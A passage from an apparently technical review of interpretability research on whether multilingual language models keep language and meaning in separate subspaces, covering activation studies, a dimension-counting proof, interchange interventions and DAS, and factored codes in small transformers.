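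Mathewson followed these patterns through the model using 39 languages and the English sentence. The average cosine between translations was 0.35 after the first layer, peaked at 0.86 after the eleventh, and fell to 0.80 after the twelfth and last. Between the seventh and eleventh layers, the distance between translations shrank by 43% while the distance between different concepts stayed almost constant. In the last layer, both distances grew by nearly half. The late drop in cosine was largest for pronouns and verbs, and did not occur for nouns that fit the sentence, such as "tree" and "bird". These figures describe distances, so they do not show how the three variance shares change from layer to layer.

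### Decoder language models

*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) studies four decoders with 27 to 141 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-70B and Aya-23-35B.

The languages were English, French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. For each of 72 words, the researchers prepared ten sentences containing it in each language. To get a topic vector for the word in a given language, they averaged the activations on these sentences and subtracted the average for a contrasting set. Topic vectors for the same word in different languages had a cosine similarity of about 0.8.

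The two-way decomposition shows how to read this number. When the contrasting set is in the same language, the language vector cancels, and the topic vector for concept $i$ against concept $k$ in language $j$ is

$$t_j = (u_i - u_k) + (r_{ij} - r_{kj}).$$

In an additive model, the cosine between a topic's vectors in two languages would therefore be 1. If instead the interaction parts are perpendicular to the shared part and to one another, and equally long in every language, the cosine equals the shared part's fraction of the squared length. A cosine of 0.8 would then mean that a fifth of each topic vector's squared length is specific to its language. Some of that fifth must be sampling error, since ten sentences is a small sample.

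The useful baseline for a cosine of 0.8 is the cosine between vectors for *different* topics in different languages, which Schut and colleagues do not report. That baseline could be well above the near-zero cosine expected of random directions in thousands of dimensions. For words without a natural opposite, such as "thermodynamics", the contrasting set was a general collection of sentences. If many topics share such a set, their vectors share a component, and even unrelated topics would have similar vectors. Schut and colleagues did find that using a language vector to move the vectors towards each other raised their similarity, which suggests that part of the interaction lies along the directions that separate the languages.

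They also tested additivity more directly. If the activation for "the capital of Canada is" were the sum of a part for Ottawa and a part for English, then mixing it with the activation for the Dutch prompt would change the language but not the answer. The accuracy of the mixtures generally lay between the accuracies in the two languages, as additivity predicts. But this could happen even if fact and language didn't combine by addition, because both activations already lead to the right city, and a mixture of two points on the same side of a linear boundary stays on that side.

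Tezuka and Inoue tracked the last token of parallel sentences in five languages through all 32 layers of three decoders, LLaMA3-8B, Mistral-7B and Aya Expanse-8B. In plots of the two largest directions of variation, the languages formed separate clouds in the first layers, moved together in the middle and separated again at the end. Dutch and Italian stayed close to English throughout, while Japanese and Korean never fully merged with it. The clouds were low-dimensional mainly in the first and last layers, according to the SVD described earlier.

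Apart from the doubt about centring, the low dimension in the first layers may arise because sentences often end in one of a few tokens, especially in Japanese and Korean, where the verb and its endings come last. In these layers, a token's activation contains little information about context and mostly reflects which token it is. Last-token activations could therefore be low-dimensional for reasons that have little to do with how the model represents the language.

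Their best evidence that languages share an arrangement of meanings comes from comparing neighbours. For each English sentence, they found the five nearest English sentences, then did the same for its translation within another language, such as Korean, and counted how many neighbours matched. The overlap peaked in the middle layers of all three models. Adding one fixed vector to every Korean sentence would not change the distances between them, so the language vector has little effect on this comparison, which tests whether the sentences have the same relative positions in both languages. The result agrees with the XLM-R result, and because the sentences were translations, it comes closer to testing additivity.

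Decoders nevertheless seem to have a large interaction. In earlier results from Punglia and colleagues, ten language directions captured as little as 42% to 59% of the difference between two translations. The corresponding figure for words on their own in NLLB-200 would be 25.7 out of 55.3, or 46%. The results are similar for two very different kinds of model, but the comparison is rough because Punglia and colleagues averaged the percentages over pairs of translations instead of pooling the variance, and their texts were maths problems.

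### A proof that separate subspaces are cheap

*There Is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality for Embedding Space Structure* (Bafna, Verma and colleagues, 2026) proves that the number of dimensions need not prevent a model from keeping language and meaning apart. When a model of fixed size learns more languages, its performance in each one tends to fall beyond a certain point. Researchers call this the curse of multilinguality, and a common explanation is that each new language leaves less space for the others.

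They start from a space in which each concept $i$ has a unit vector $z_i$, and assume that the cosine between any two concepts is below some number $\gamma < 1$. They then require a multilingual space to meet three conditions. Within every language, the similarities between concepts must have the same order as in the original space. Each word must be closer to all of its translations than to any word for another concept, in any language. No two words may have the same vector, which rules out the trivial solution of giving all translations identical vectors.

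Their solution gives each language a vector $w_j$ in a few new dimensions and joins the two lists of numbers end to end. If the language vectors also have length one, the result is

$$x_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,(z_i \oplus w_j),$$

where $\oplus$ stands for the joining and the factor restores the length to one. This is a direct sum, with concepts and languages in perpendicular subspaces and no interaction. The cosine between two words is then just the average of two cosines:

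$$x_{ij} \cdot x_{kl} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(z_i \cdot z_k + w_j \cdot w_l).$$

Within one language, $w_j \cdot w_l = 1$, so the similarity is $\tfrac12(z_i \cdot z_k + 1)$ and the order of the concepts does not change. Two translations have a similarity of $\tfrac12(1 + w_j \cdot w_l)$, while words for different concepts have a similarity below $\tfrac12(\gamma + 1)$. Translations are therefore closer than words for different concepts if $w_j \cdot w_l > \gamma$ for every pair of languages. To keep the words distinct, $w_j \cdot w_l$ must also be below a second limit $\rho < 1$.

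The lower limit on $w_j \cdot w_l$ means that any two language vectors must be closer together than the closest two concepts, so the languages have to sit in a narrow cone. The number of vectors that fit into such a cone without getting too close to one another grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, provided that $\rho$ is close enough to 1. The number of extra dimensions needed therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of languages.

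A logarithm can hide a large constant, so Bafna and colleagues work out a case with 7,000 languages, roughly the number in the world. They take $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\rho = 0.99$ and show that 30 extra dimensions are enough. One dimension is common to all languages, and the other 29 hold a vector $y_j$ of length one that is specific to each:

$$w_j = \sqrt{0.945}\; e_0 + \sqrt{0.055}\; y_j, \qquad w_j \cdot w_l = 0.945 + 0.055\; y_j \cdot y_l .$$

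The cosine stays between 0.9 and 0.99 as long as $y_j \cdot y_l$ is between −9/11 and 9/11. If we choose the $y_j$ at random, a given pair falls outside this range with a probability of about 3.35 × 10⁻⁸. There are about 24.5 million pairs, so the expected number outside the range is 0.82. Since this is less than one, some choice of vectors must have no pairs outside the range.

They also prove that no other arrangement can use fundamentally fewer dimensions. The translations of a concept into $L$ languages are $L$ points on a sphere, separated by at least some minimum angle. The number of such points that fit on a sphere grows at most exponentially with its dimension, so the dimension must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of $L$.

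The theorem removes one objection to the subspace decomposition hypothesis, but it is not evidence that training finds this solution. It also assumes that every language has the same concepts with the same relations between them, as Bafna and colleagues acknowledge. The 30-dimensional solution also leaves little margin for error. One can identify a word's language by taking the dot product of its language part with each $w_j$ and choosing the largest, but the dot product for the correct language is only guaranteed to exceed the others by 0.01. A model whose activations also vary for other reasons would probably need more dimensions.

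Bafna and colleagues trained four-layer encoders on up to 100 languages, in eight settings that differed in how they allotted the training data and which languages they evaluated. In four settings, the arrangement of concepts within languages and the alignment between languages both deteriorated as they added languages. In the other four, at least one measure stayed stable or improved, and these were generally the settings in which the evaluated languages kept most of their training text. This fits the idea that the limiting factor is data rather than dimensions. Even so, the models were far from the ideal. On two of the three test sets, too few texts met the proof's strict alignment condition to show any trend, so the main results use a weaker condition that compares a text only with candidates in the target language.

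### High overlap in trained encoders

The same encoders provide the one direct comparison of a concept subspace with a language subspace. The data were texts translated into about 90 languages, each text counting as one "concept". For the language subspace, Bafna and colleagues took the differences between translations of the same text. For the concept subspace, they took the differences between different texts in the same language. They applied SVD to each set and kept just enough directions to account for 20% of the sum of the squared singular values. If these subspaces have $d_l$ and $d_c$ dimensions in a space of $D$, the overlap is

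$$O = \frac{\overline{\cos^2\theta} - \max(d_c, d_l)/D}{1 - \max(d_c, d_l)/D},$$

where $\overline{\cos^2\theta}$ is the average squared cosine of the principal angles. The correction subtracts the value that random subspaces would give, so $O$ is 1 when the smaller subspace lies inside the larger one and 0 when the overlap is what chance would produce. (Perpendicular subspaces would score slightly below zero, although Bafna and colleagues describe their ideal solution as having zero overlap.)

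They report that the overlap was "generally high" in every setting and for every number of languages, though they show the values only in a graph. Because of how they built the subspaces, this is much weaker evidence against separate subspaces than it appears, even though the models had room for separate ones.

The difference between two translations, in languages $j$ and $l$, and the difference between two concepts $i$ and $k$ in one language are

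$$h_{ij} - h_{il} = (v_j - v_l) + (r_{ij} - r_{il}), \qquad h_{ij} - h_{kj} = (u_i - u_k) + (r_{ij} - r_{kj}).$$

The concept vector cancels from the first and the language vector from the second, as intended. The interaction remains in both. To see what SVD makes of this, we need the matrix of summed products whose eigenvectors are the singular directions. Write

$$U = q\sum_i u_i u_i^\top, \qquad V = p\sum_j v_j v_j^\top, \qquad R = \sum_{i,j} r_{ij} r_{ij}^\top$$

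for the contributions of concepts, languages and interaction. If we sum over all pairs of translations, the products of $v_j$ with $r_{ij}$ cancel, because the interaction averages to zero over the concepts. The same happens for the other set of differences. The two matrices come out as

$$q\,(V + R) \quad \text{for the language differences}, \qquad p\,(U + R) \quad \text{for the concept differences}.$$

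(Centring changes this very little when there are many languages.) Both subspaces therefore contain directions from the same matrix $R$, and they can overlap heavily even if every concept vector is perpendicular to every language vector.

For example, suppose a grid has two concepts, with vectors (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0), and two languages, with vectors (0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0). Suppose also that the interaction is (0, 0, 2) for the first concept in the first language and the second concept in the second, and (0, 0, −2) for the other two combinations. The differences between translations are then (0, 2, 4) and (0, 2, −4), and the differences between concepts are (2, 0, 4) and (2, 0, −4). In each set, the third axis accounts for 80% of the squared length, so the 20% rule keeps only that axis. The measured overlap is therefore 1, although the concept and language subspaces are perpendicular.

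A smaller interaction could also matter. With the variance shares of NLLB-200 for words on their own, the interaction would make up 54% of the language matrix and 40% of the concept matrix. With the shares for words in an English sentence, it would make up 89% and 33%. Bafna and colleagues do not report the shares for their own encoders, but they scaled every activation to length one before taking differences, which can add some interaction. In the orthogonal version of the earlier example, dividing the vectors for "king" and "bridge" in French by their lengths changes their third coordinates from 1 and 1 to 0.45 and 0.58, so the difference between the two concepts points slightly along the language axis.

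Each subspace also keeps only 20% of the squared total, so it contains just the few directions with the largest variation, and the overlap doesn't measure the other 80%. The average cosine between these encoders' activations was high, so the activations lie in a narrow cone, and a few dominant directions could easily appear in both subspaces. The correction for chance assumes random subspaces of the full space, but random subspaces with the data's own spectrum would have been a fairer baseline.

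The choice of models also weakens the evidence. They have four layers, and the vector for each text is the activation at its opening marker. The models were trained only to fill in missing words, so training did not directly push that activation to represent the text's meaning. Bafna and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and leave larger models to future work.

Bafna and colleagues also estimated how many dimensions the language differences use, and found that the effective dimension grew with the number of languages, to as much as half of the whole space. Mathewson's figure for NLLB-200 was much lower, at 13.3 out of 1,024, but the two are hardly comparable. Bafna and colleagues used $D_1$ instead of $D_2$ and, more importantly, applied it to $V + R$, whereas Mathewson applied his measure to the language vectors alone. A large interaction spread over many directions would raise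 their figure without changing his.

Applying SVD to the averages is a simple remedy for most of these problems, because the interaction cancels there and leaves only $U$ and $V$. Bafna and colleagues already have the parallel texts for this, and Mathewson already has the concept and language vectors. None of the decoder studies described here reports the angle between the language and meaning subspaces, so this method has not yet been used to test whether the two are orthogonal in the models that matter most.

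## Whether the model uses the subspaces separately

The model may not use the concept and language subspaces separately even if they are at right angles, because later layers may ignore some of the information in an activation or read it along other directions. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. Linear probes correctly identified the continent of 96% of cities not used to fit them. The researchers then used a related probing method to find a subspace for the continent, and replaced that part of one city's activation with another city's. The model gave the other city's continent only 21% of the time. The comparison is rough because the probes used layer 7 and the replacement was at layer 16, but it shows that a model does not always rely on a subspace from which a probe can read an attribute.

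### The interchange intervention

The replacement in that experiment is an interchange intervention, which many researchers call activation patching. It works as follows.

1. Run the model on a base prompt, such as "Paris is in the continent of", and check that it answers correctly.
2. Run it on a source prompt, such as "Tokyo is a large city", and record the activation at a chosen layer for the last token of the city's name.
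3. Run the base prompt again. At the same layer, on the last token of "Paris", replace the part of the activation inside the subspace with Tokyo's part, and leave the rest alone.
4. Let the remaining layers run as usual, and record the answer.
5. Repeat with base prompts about other attributes, such as "People in Paris speak".

If $P$ is the projection onto the subspace, the third step changes the activation to

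$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + P\,(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}).$$

If a subspace encodes only the continent, replacing the part of the activation in that subspace should change the answer to the first prompt from "Europe" to "Asia" and leave the answer about the language as "French". The test needs both results, because replacing the whole activation would change the continent along with everything else, and replacing nothing would leave the language unchanged.

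In the orthogonal version of the small example from earlier sections, the third coordinate encodes only language. "Bridge" is (−1, 1, 1) in French, and "king" is (2, 0, −1) in Finnish. Replacing the third coordinate of French "bridge" with that of Finnish "king" gives (−1, 1, −1), which is exactly "bridge" in Finnish.

The swap fails in the tilted version, even though a linear probe can still read both attributes. French "bridge" is now (−0.4, 1, 0.8) and Finnish "king" is (1.4, 0, −0.8). Their dot products with the language direction, (0.6, 0, 0.8), are 0.4 and 0.2, so the swap moves the activation by only −0.2 along that direction, while changing French to Finnish takes a move of −2. The concept vector for "king" leans towards the French end of the language direction, which cancels most of the difference between the languages.

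No other subspace gives an exact swap here either. An exact swap would have to read the language from the vertical axis and write it along the tilted one, but the projection reads and writes along the same directions. The standard interchange intervention can therefore fail even when two attributes have separate subspaces, if those subspaces are not perpendicular. The problem should be smaller when they are close to perpendicular, as unrelated subspaces usually are in a space of thousands of dimensions.

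### Distributed alignment search

An experimenter can test a subspace from SVD or a probe, or search directly for one that passes the test. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, searches directly. It starts with $k$ perpendicular directions and performs interchange interventions on many pairs of prompts. After each batch, it compares the model's answers with the ones a perfect swap would give, and adjusts the directions by gradient descent to bring the two closer. The model's weights stay fixed.

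SVD finds the directions along which an attribute varies most, whereas DAS finds directions along which a swap changes the model's behaviour. DAS can therefore find a direction that strongly affects later layers but accounts for very little variance. However, it requires the right answer for every swap, and it searches thousands of dimensions for any directions that produce that answer.

The original training objective rewards only a change in the target attribute. Huang and colleagues added a second term that penalises changes to the other attributes, and called the result multi-task DAS.

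### City attributes in Llama 2 7B

RAVEL is a collection of prompts about five kinds of things, including cities, Nobel laureates and verbs, with several attributes for each. The city tests used 800 cities for which Llama 2 7B had high accuracy (97% of its answers were correct), and the swaps took place at the last token of the city's name. *Cause* is the percentage of swaps after which the model gives the source city's value for the target attribute. *Isolation* is the percentage after which it still gives the base city's value for a non-target attribute, averaged over the five non-target attributes. The table shows results for cities that were not in the training data. "Language" means the language that people speak in the city.

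| Target attribute | DAS: cause | DAS: isolation | Multi-task DAS: cause | Multi-task DAS: isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| continent | 86.4 | 67.3 | 69.2 | 92.1 |
| country | 83.8 | 30.1 | 65.6 | 82.7 |
| language | 74.0 | 36.3 | 51.7 | 86.4 |
| latitude | 63.2 | 52.7 | 47.6 | 91.4 |
| longitude | 56.6 | 50.3 | 46.0 | 93.1 |
| timezone | 74.0 | 71.0 | 62.4 | 92.9 |
| average | 73.0 | 51.3 | 57.1 | 89.8 |

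Swapping a subspace found by ordinary DAS usually changes the target attribute, but it also changes the other attributes about half the time. For example, swapping the continent subspace also changed the timezone 62% of the time. Multi-task DAS greatly reduces these side effects, but more of its swaps fail to change the target.

A high isolation score means little without a high cause score. An intervention that did nothing would score about 97% on isolation and near zero on cause, for an average of just under 50%. Multi-task DAS does clearly better on cities, with an average of 73%. On unseen verbs, with attributes such as the past tense and the pronunciation, it scored 90.2% on isolation and 8.8% on cause, for an average of 49.5%, which is hardly better than doing nothing.

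Some of the entanglement comes from the facts and the wording of the answers. Most of the timezone answers begin with a continent, as in "Asia/Shanghai", so a swap that changed only the continent might also change the timezone. A country also determines its continent. If a swap makes the model place Paris in Japan, the model passes the isolation test only if it still places Paris in Europe. A model that keeps its facts consistent would therefore fail, however its subspaces are arranged.

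Huang and colleagues found it hard to separate country from language, and latitude from longitude, with all five supervised methods they tried. Language and continent were easier to separate. Separation improved in deeper layers. For the country subspace from multi-task DAS, isolation rose from about 50% at layer 8 to 80% at layer 16.

The sizes of the subspaces make it harder to read these results as support for the subspace decomposition hypothesis. The experiments tried 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 dimensions, and one of the larger sizes worked best for most attributes. Multi-task DAS also did well with about 4% of the dimensions. Six subspaces of 2,048 dimensions cannot be disjoint in a space of 4,096, but each can still meet both requirements on most prompts because the test checks only whether the answers change.

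### Translating an averaged concept

A word's meaning and its language can vary independently, unlike facts about a city, which constrain one another. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, used this independence in a series of interchange interventions on translation prompts. Each prompt gave five example translations from one language into another, then a word for the model to translate. All the swaps replaced whole activations instead of only the part in one subspace.

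In their first experiment, the researchers copied the activation at the last token of a source prompt into a target prompt, one layer at a time. The source prompt might ask for a translation of "book" from German into Italian, and the target prompt for a translation of "lemon" from French into Chinese. When they copied the activation at any layer up to 11, Llama 2 7B still answered "lemon" in Chinese. From layer 12 to about layer 16 it answered "lemon" in Italian, and after that it answered "book" in Italian.

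The swaps in the middle layers changed the output language but not the concept, so they met both requirements. But they don't show that language and concept occupy separate subspaces, because the concept seems not to have reached that token yet. The model had separated the two attributes by layer and token position. The order in which it processes language and concept depends on the task. Dumas and colleagues note that Fierro and colleagues (2025) found the reverse when models recall facts in several languages.

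The second experiment moved the swap to the last token of the word to be translated, at a chosen layer and every layer after it. When the swap replaced "lemon" with "book" starting at any layer from 0 to 15, Llama tended to answer with the Chinese word for "book". A model could do this either by translating directly from the source language into Chinese, which would require a concept tied to the source language, or by using a concept independent of language.

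To distinguish these explanations, the researchers averaged the activations for one concept over five source prompts, with the word in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and inserted the average. They reasoned that mixing five language-specific concepts should lower the probability of the correct Chinese word, but the probability was higher than with a single source. Averaging over five prompts with the same pair of languages did not raise it, so the gain did not come merely from smoothing out differences between prompts. One possible reason for the gain is that a word with two meanings in German may have only one in Russian.

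The two-way decomposition shows what the averaging removes. For a concept $i$ in five languages,

$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_j h_{ij} = m + u_i + \frac{1}{5}\sum_j (v_j + r_{ij}).$$

If the five interactions were unrelated, their average would have only a fifth of their usual squared length. The model can therefore translate these words without most of the interaction. Simple translation does not seem to depend on the interaction, even though it was large in the models of the previous section.

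The same improvement appeared in five other models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, including Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B. Another experiment inserted averaged concepts into a prompt for a definition. Llama 2 7B's definitions were about as close in meaning to dictionary definitions as those it gave when prompted with the word itself, as scored by a separate model.

These results are good evidence for concept vectors that the model can use without knowing the source language, but weaker evidence that language has its own subspace. The instruction to answer in Chinese came from examples earlier in the prompt, which the swap did not touch, so the swap was unlikely to change the output language. The words were also simple. Dumas and colleagues point out that they did not test words whose meaning is closely tied to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being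 alone in the woods.

### Removing the language subspace

Zhao and colleagues tested a language subspace directly by removing it. They found the subspace with LSAR and removed it from the middle layers of their ten models, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. They then put the language part back in higher layers so that the models could still answer in the right language. The main test was MGSM, which has 250 school maths problems in each of eleven languages.

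| Average accuracy on MGSM (%) | Unchanged | Language subspace removed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 56.4 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.8 | 70.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.6 | 80.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.2 | 85.4 |
| R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B | 44.7 | 48.2 |
| QwQ-32B | 83.3 | 84.6 |

All ten models improved on MGSM, by 1.7 percentage points on average. They also improved on tests of common sense and general knowledge, often by more. The smallest gains on MGSM mean little, since the unchanged Qwen2.5-3B scored 56.4% in one comparison and 55.8% in another. Some of the larger relative gains come from only a few problems. For example, R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B doubled its accuracy in Swahili by going from 8 correct answers to 16 (3.2% to 6.4%). But improvements in ten models on three tests are unlikely to be due to chance.

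Zhao and colleagues conclude that language and reasoning are separable. Their results support this in that removing the language subspace from the middle layers does not harm reasoning. But the results also count against the stricter claim that the model uses the two independently. Removing the subspace raised accuracy, and strengthening the language part lowered it, most steeply in QwQ-32B. If reasoning did not depend on the language subspace at all, removing it would have left accuracy unchanged. In the unmodified models, the language of a problem must therefore interfere slightly with solving it.

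A competing explanation is that the removal moves the other languages towards English, in which most of these models reason best. In plots of the two largest directions of variation, the activations for other languages moved towards those for English, and Qwen2.5-7B increasingly answered in English when the researchers removed more of the language part. This can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy on the English problems also rose in seven of the ten models, usually by two points or less. A small disturbance of the middle layers might itself improve accuracy, so the most important comparison is with removing a different subspace of the same size, but the main results compare only the changed and unchanged models.

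Removing the language subspace in the upper layers had a clearer effect on the language of the answers, sharply reducing the share that were in the language of the question. Those layers evidently use the subspace to set the output language, as the hypothesis predicts.

*DePass* tracked how the language and semantic parts of each activation at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct contributed to the final activation, while keeping the attention weights and neuron activations at their original values. For a question about the native language of the mathematician Thomas Stieltjes, the semantic part favoured tokens such as "Dutch" and "Holland", whether the prompt was in English, French or German. The language part favoured tokens such as "né" for the French prompt and "nicht" for the German one.

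These examples fit the hypothesis, but they are few and informal. The method also takes the attention weights and neuron activations from the complete activation, so neither part can change how the model processes the other. It can show what each part contributes to the original answer, but not whether the model would treat the concept the same way in another language.

### Subspaces from the weights of attention heads

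Another way to find directions the model uses is to start from its weights. An attention head's weights determine which directions of the residual stream it can copy from, so a subspace derived from them is one that some component reads. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau applied this idea to two groups of heads in Llama 2 7B. One group copies the meanings of whole words, and the other copies text token by token. They turned each group's weights into a matrix that, when applied to an activation, extracts the information those heads carry.

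The researchers tested the matrices on analogies like the one between "king" and "queen". For capitals, they recorded activations for countries and cities after the words "She travelled to". They then added the difference between the Athens and Greece activations to another country's activation, and checked whether the result was nearest to the activation for that country's capital. Unprocessed activations gave at best about 50% accuracy. With the matrix from the concept heads applied, accuracy was about as high as when they prompted the model with the same task. The matrix from the token heads helped instead with differences in word form, such as "code" and "coding", raising accuracy on those analogies from about 30% to about 80%.

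The two groups of heads thus carry different information about the same word, one closer to its meaning and the other to its spelling. The subspace decomposition hypothesis describes this sort of division, although spelling is not the same attribute as language. Good results on analogies do not show that the two subspaces are disjoint, or that a swap in one would not affect behaviour that depends on the other.

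### Months, weekdays and ordinary addition

The clearest case of a model keeping two attributes apart and then combining them comes from questions such as "What is six months after August?" Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers these, along with similar questions about weekdays and hours and ordinary sums such as 6 + 8. They used DAS to find separate subspaces for the starting month, the number of months to add and the answer, with up to eight dimensions each. (For hours and ordinary sums they allowed up to sixteen.)

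Each swap tested both requirements at once, because the answer is right only if one input changes and the other stays the same. For example, if the base question is which month comes two months after April and the source question is which comes six months after October, swapping the starting month should give December, two months after October. Just before the MLP in layer 18, swaps of either input worked more than 95% of the time on the questions about months, weekdays and hours. Any overlap between the two subspaces must therefore have contained little information needed for the answers.

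Immediately after that MLP, the success rate for swapping the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, while swapping the answer began to work almost perfectly. The model had combined the two inputs into a sum, and they were no longer available separately. Claims about separate subspaces have to specify a layer partly because a model may keep two attributes apart only until the layer where it combines them.

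The researchers traced most of this step to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer's MLP. Setting their outputs to zero lowered accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, whereas zeroing all the other neurons in the MLP lowered it only to 86%. Each neuron in this kind of MLP multiplies two numbers, which it computes from separate weighted sums of the activation. On the questions about months, weekdays and hours, one weighted sum depended on the starting point and the other on the amount to add in about 17 of the 28 neurons. In the rest, both sums depended on both inputs. On ordinary addition, this was true of all 28, and the two inputs were also harder to swap separately.

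Llama represented the intermediate sum in month questions as an ordinary number. When the researchers swapped the answer subspace from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, Llama tended to answer "February", the month that corresponds to 14. The reverse swap made it complete a sum with 14 (or sometimes 114) instead of naming a month. Even when Llama gave the wrong month for twenty months after October, a swap could reveal the correct intermediate sum of 30. Subspaces for the same variable in different tasks also overlapped most in similar layers, which fits a shared mechanism.

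The study also found a clear geometric structure that apparently plays no part in the calculation. Llama arranges the months in a circle at the token for the starting month. But the addition takes place at the last token, where the researchers could not reliably find a circle of months until layers 22 to 25, well after the sum had appeared. Someone who saw only the first circle might have wrongly concluded that Llama adds six months by moving halfway around it.

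### The dormant-pathway objection

A successful swap may also be misleading. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, showed that changing a subspace can produce the expected answer through a pathway that the model does not normally use. Their argument needs one direction that varies with the attribute but has no effect on the output, and a second, "dormant" direction that could affect the output but stays at the same value whatever the attribute.

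The problem can occur even in a network with three hidden numbers. Suppose the input $x$ is 1 for French and −1 for Finnish, the hidden numbers are $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second number plus the third. The output equals $x$ and comes entirely from the third number. Swapping only the first number between a French and a Finnish input has no effect because the output isn't computed from it, and neither does swapping only the second, which is always zero.

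The subspace spanned by (1, 1, 0) lies halfway between these two useless directions. The French activation is (1, 0, 1) and the Finnish one is (−1, 0, −1). Replacing the French activation's component in this subspace with the Finnish one gives (0, −1, 1), and the output is −2 + 1 = −1. The output has switched from French to Finnish, even though the third number, which normally carries the language, still has its French value. The change comes from the second number, which now has a value it never has on a real input.

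DAS would accept this subspace because it looks for any swap that gives the right answer. Makelov and colleagues found such subspaces in GPT-2, including one in a task where the model has to work out which of two named people receives something. The problem arises easily among the neurons inside an MLP. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on what it writes. The researchers did not reject subspace swapping altogether, and they described a case in the same task where earlier work on the model's attention heads supported the subspace that DAS had found.

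Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because some reasonable explanations also meet it. A model may represent an attribute along a direction with a component that later weights ignore, so finding such a component does not prove that the explanation is wrong. They also attributed the examples in GPT-2 to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their subspaces. Their objection to the definition seems right, but a successful swap still needs support from other evidence, because in the three-number network the swap succeeds even though the explanation is false.

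This concern is serious for RAVEL, where DAS searched for subspaces of hundreds or thousands of dimensions, although testing on unseen cities gives some protection. It is less serious for the study of months, which also identified the neurons that do the addition and showed that removing those neurons impairs it. It is least serious for the work of Dumas and colleagues, who did not search for a subspace.

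Subspaces from SVD of the language vectors avoid the basic form of this problem. If a direction is dormant for language, every language has the same average along it, so no language vector has a component in that direction and SVD leaves it out. A swap inside the subspace therefore cannot activate it. The swap could still create a combination of language and concept that the model has never processed, and noise in the averages could add a small part of a dormant direction to the subspace. Even so, swapping an SVD-derived language subspace between words, and checking that the language changes while the concept stays the same, would test the hypothesis more convincingly than a swap in a subspace that DAS had trained to make the swap succeed.

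## Models with known structure, and the search for subspaces without labels

A language model is trained only to predict the next token, so separate subspaces would have to arise because they make prediction easier. They could do this by using fewer dimensions, for example. *Transformers learn factored representations* develops this idea for small transformers trained on artificial data. The researchers designed the process that generated the data, so they knew every attribute behind it.

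### Joint and factored codes

Suppose that two hidden switches influence a text, and that a reader sees the tokens but not the switches. To predict the next token as well as possible, a model has to keep track of how likely each combination of settings is. Suppose the text so far implies that the first switch is on with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.3, independently of each other. A *joint code* stores the probabilities of all four combinations (both on, only the first on, only the second on, both off):

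$$(0.8\times 0.3,\; 0.8\times 0.7,\; 0.2\times 0.3,\; 0.2\times 0.7) = (0.24,\; 0.56,\; 0.06,\; 0.14).$$

These numbers always add up to 1, so they vary in only three dimensions. A *factored code* stores just the pair (0.8, 0.3), with a perpendicular axis for each switch. It uses two dimensions and loses no information, because the pair determines all four probabilities.

The saving grows quickly with the number of switches. If a process has $N$ parts, or *factors*, with $d_1, \dots, d_N$ possible states, the two codes need

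$$\prod_n d_n - 1 \;\text{ dimensions (joint)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_n (d_n - 1) \;\text{ dimensions (factored)}.$$

A joint code needs 1,023 dimensions to represent ten binary switches, while a factored code needs 10. A residual stream of 4,096 dimensions can hold at most seven three-state factors in a joint code, or 2,048 in a factored code.

For 101 concepts in 135 languages, the formulas give 13,634 and 234, the same numbers as for the two-way decomposition with and without interaction. (Both counts give every language room of its own, although the cost of adding languages can be merely logarithmic if their vectors overlap.) The connection is easy to see with two switches. If they are on with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the joint code equals

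$$\tfrac14(1,1,1,1) + \tfrac12\big(p-\tfrac12\big)(1,1,-1,-1) + \tfrac12\big(q-\tfrac12\big)(1,-1,1,-1) + \big(p-\tfrac12\big)\big(q-\tfrac12\big)(1,-1,-1,1).$$

The second term depends only on the first switch, and the third term only on the second switch. The last term is an interaction with its own direction, which the factored code leaves out. The directions for the two switches are perpendicular even in the joint code, and a linear probe can read $p$ from the joint code by adding its first two numbers. We therefore can't distinguish the two codes by checking for perpendicular averages or successful probes, but we can by counting dimensions.

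Leaving out the interaction loses information when the switches are correlated. Suppose the tokens so far show only that the two switches have the same setting. The joint code is then (0.5, 0, 0, 0.5), while the factored code is (0.5, 0.5), the same as if the tokens had revealed nothing. If a later token shows that the first switch is on, a model with the joint code can infer that the second is on too, but a model with the factored code can't.

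The factored code is lossless if the factors are *conditionally independent*, which means that once we have seen the tokens, learning more about one factor gives us no information about the others. Real text can break this condition. For example, "Gift" on its own could be the English word for a present or the German word for poison. A model should connect each meaning with its language, but a purely factored code for language and meaning cannot store that connection.

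### Five hidden processes behind one stream of tokens

The researchers generated their data from five hidden processes that run in parallel. At each step, three of the processes each emit one of three symbols, and the other two each emit one of four. Each combination of five symbols becomes a single token, so there are $3^3 \times 4^2 = 432$ tokens. The model receives only arbitrary token numbers and has to learn the five-process structure from patterns in the data.

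Two numbers are enough to describe what can be inferred about each process from the past tokens. A factored code should therefore have $5 \times 2 = 10$ dimensions, and a joint code should have $3^5 - 1 = 242$. The joint code would vary very little along some directions, so 135 dimensions would account for 95% of its variance.

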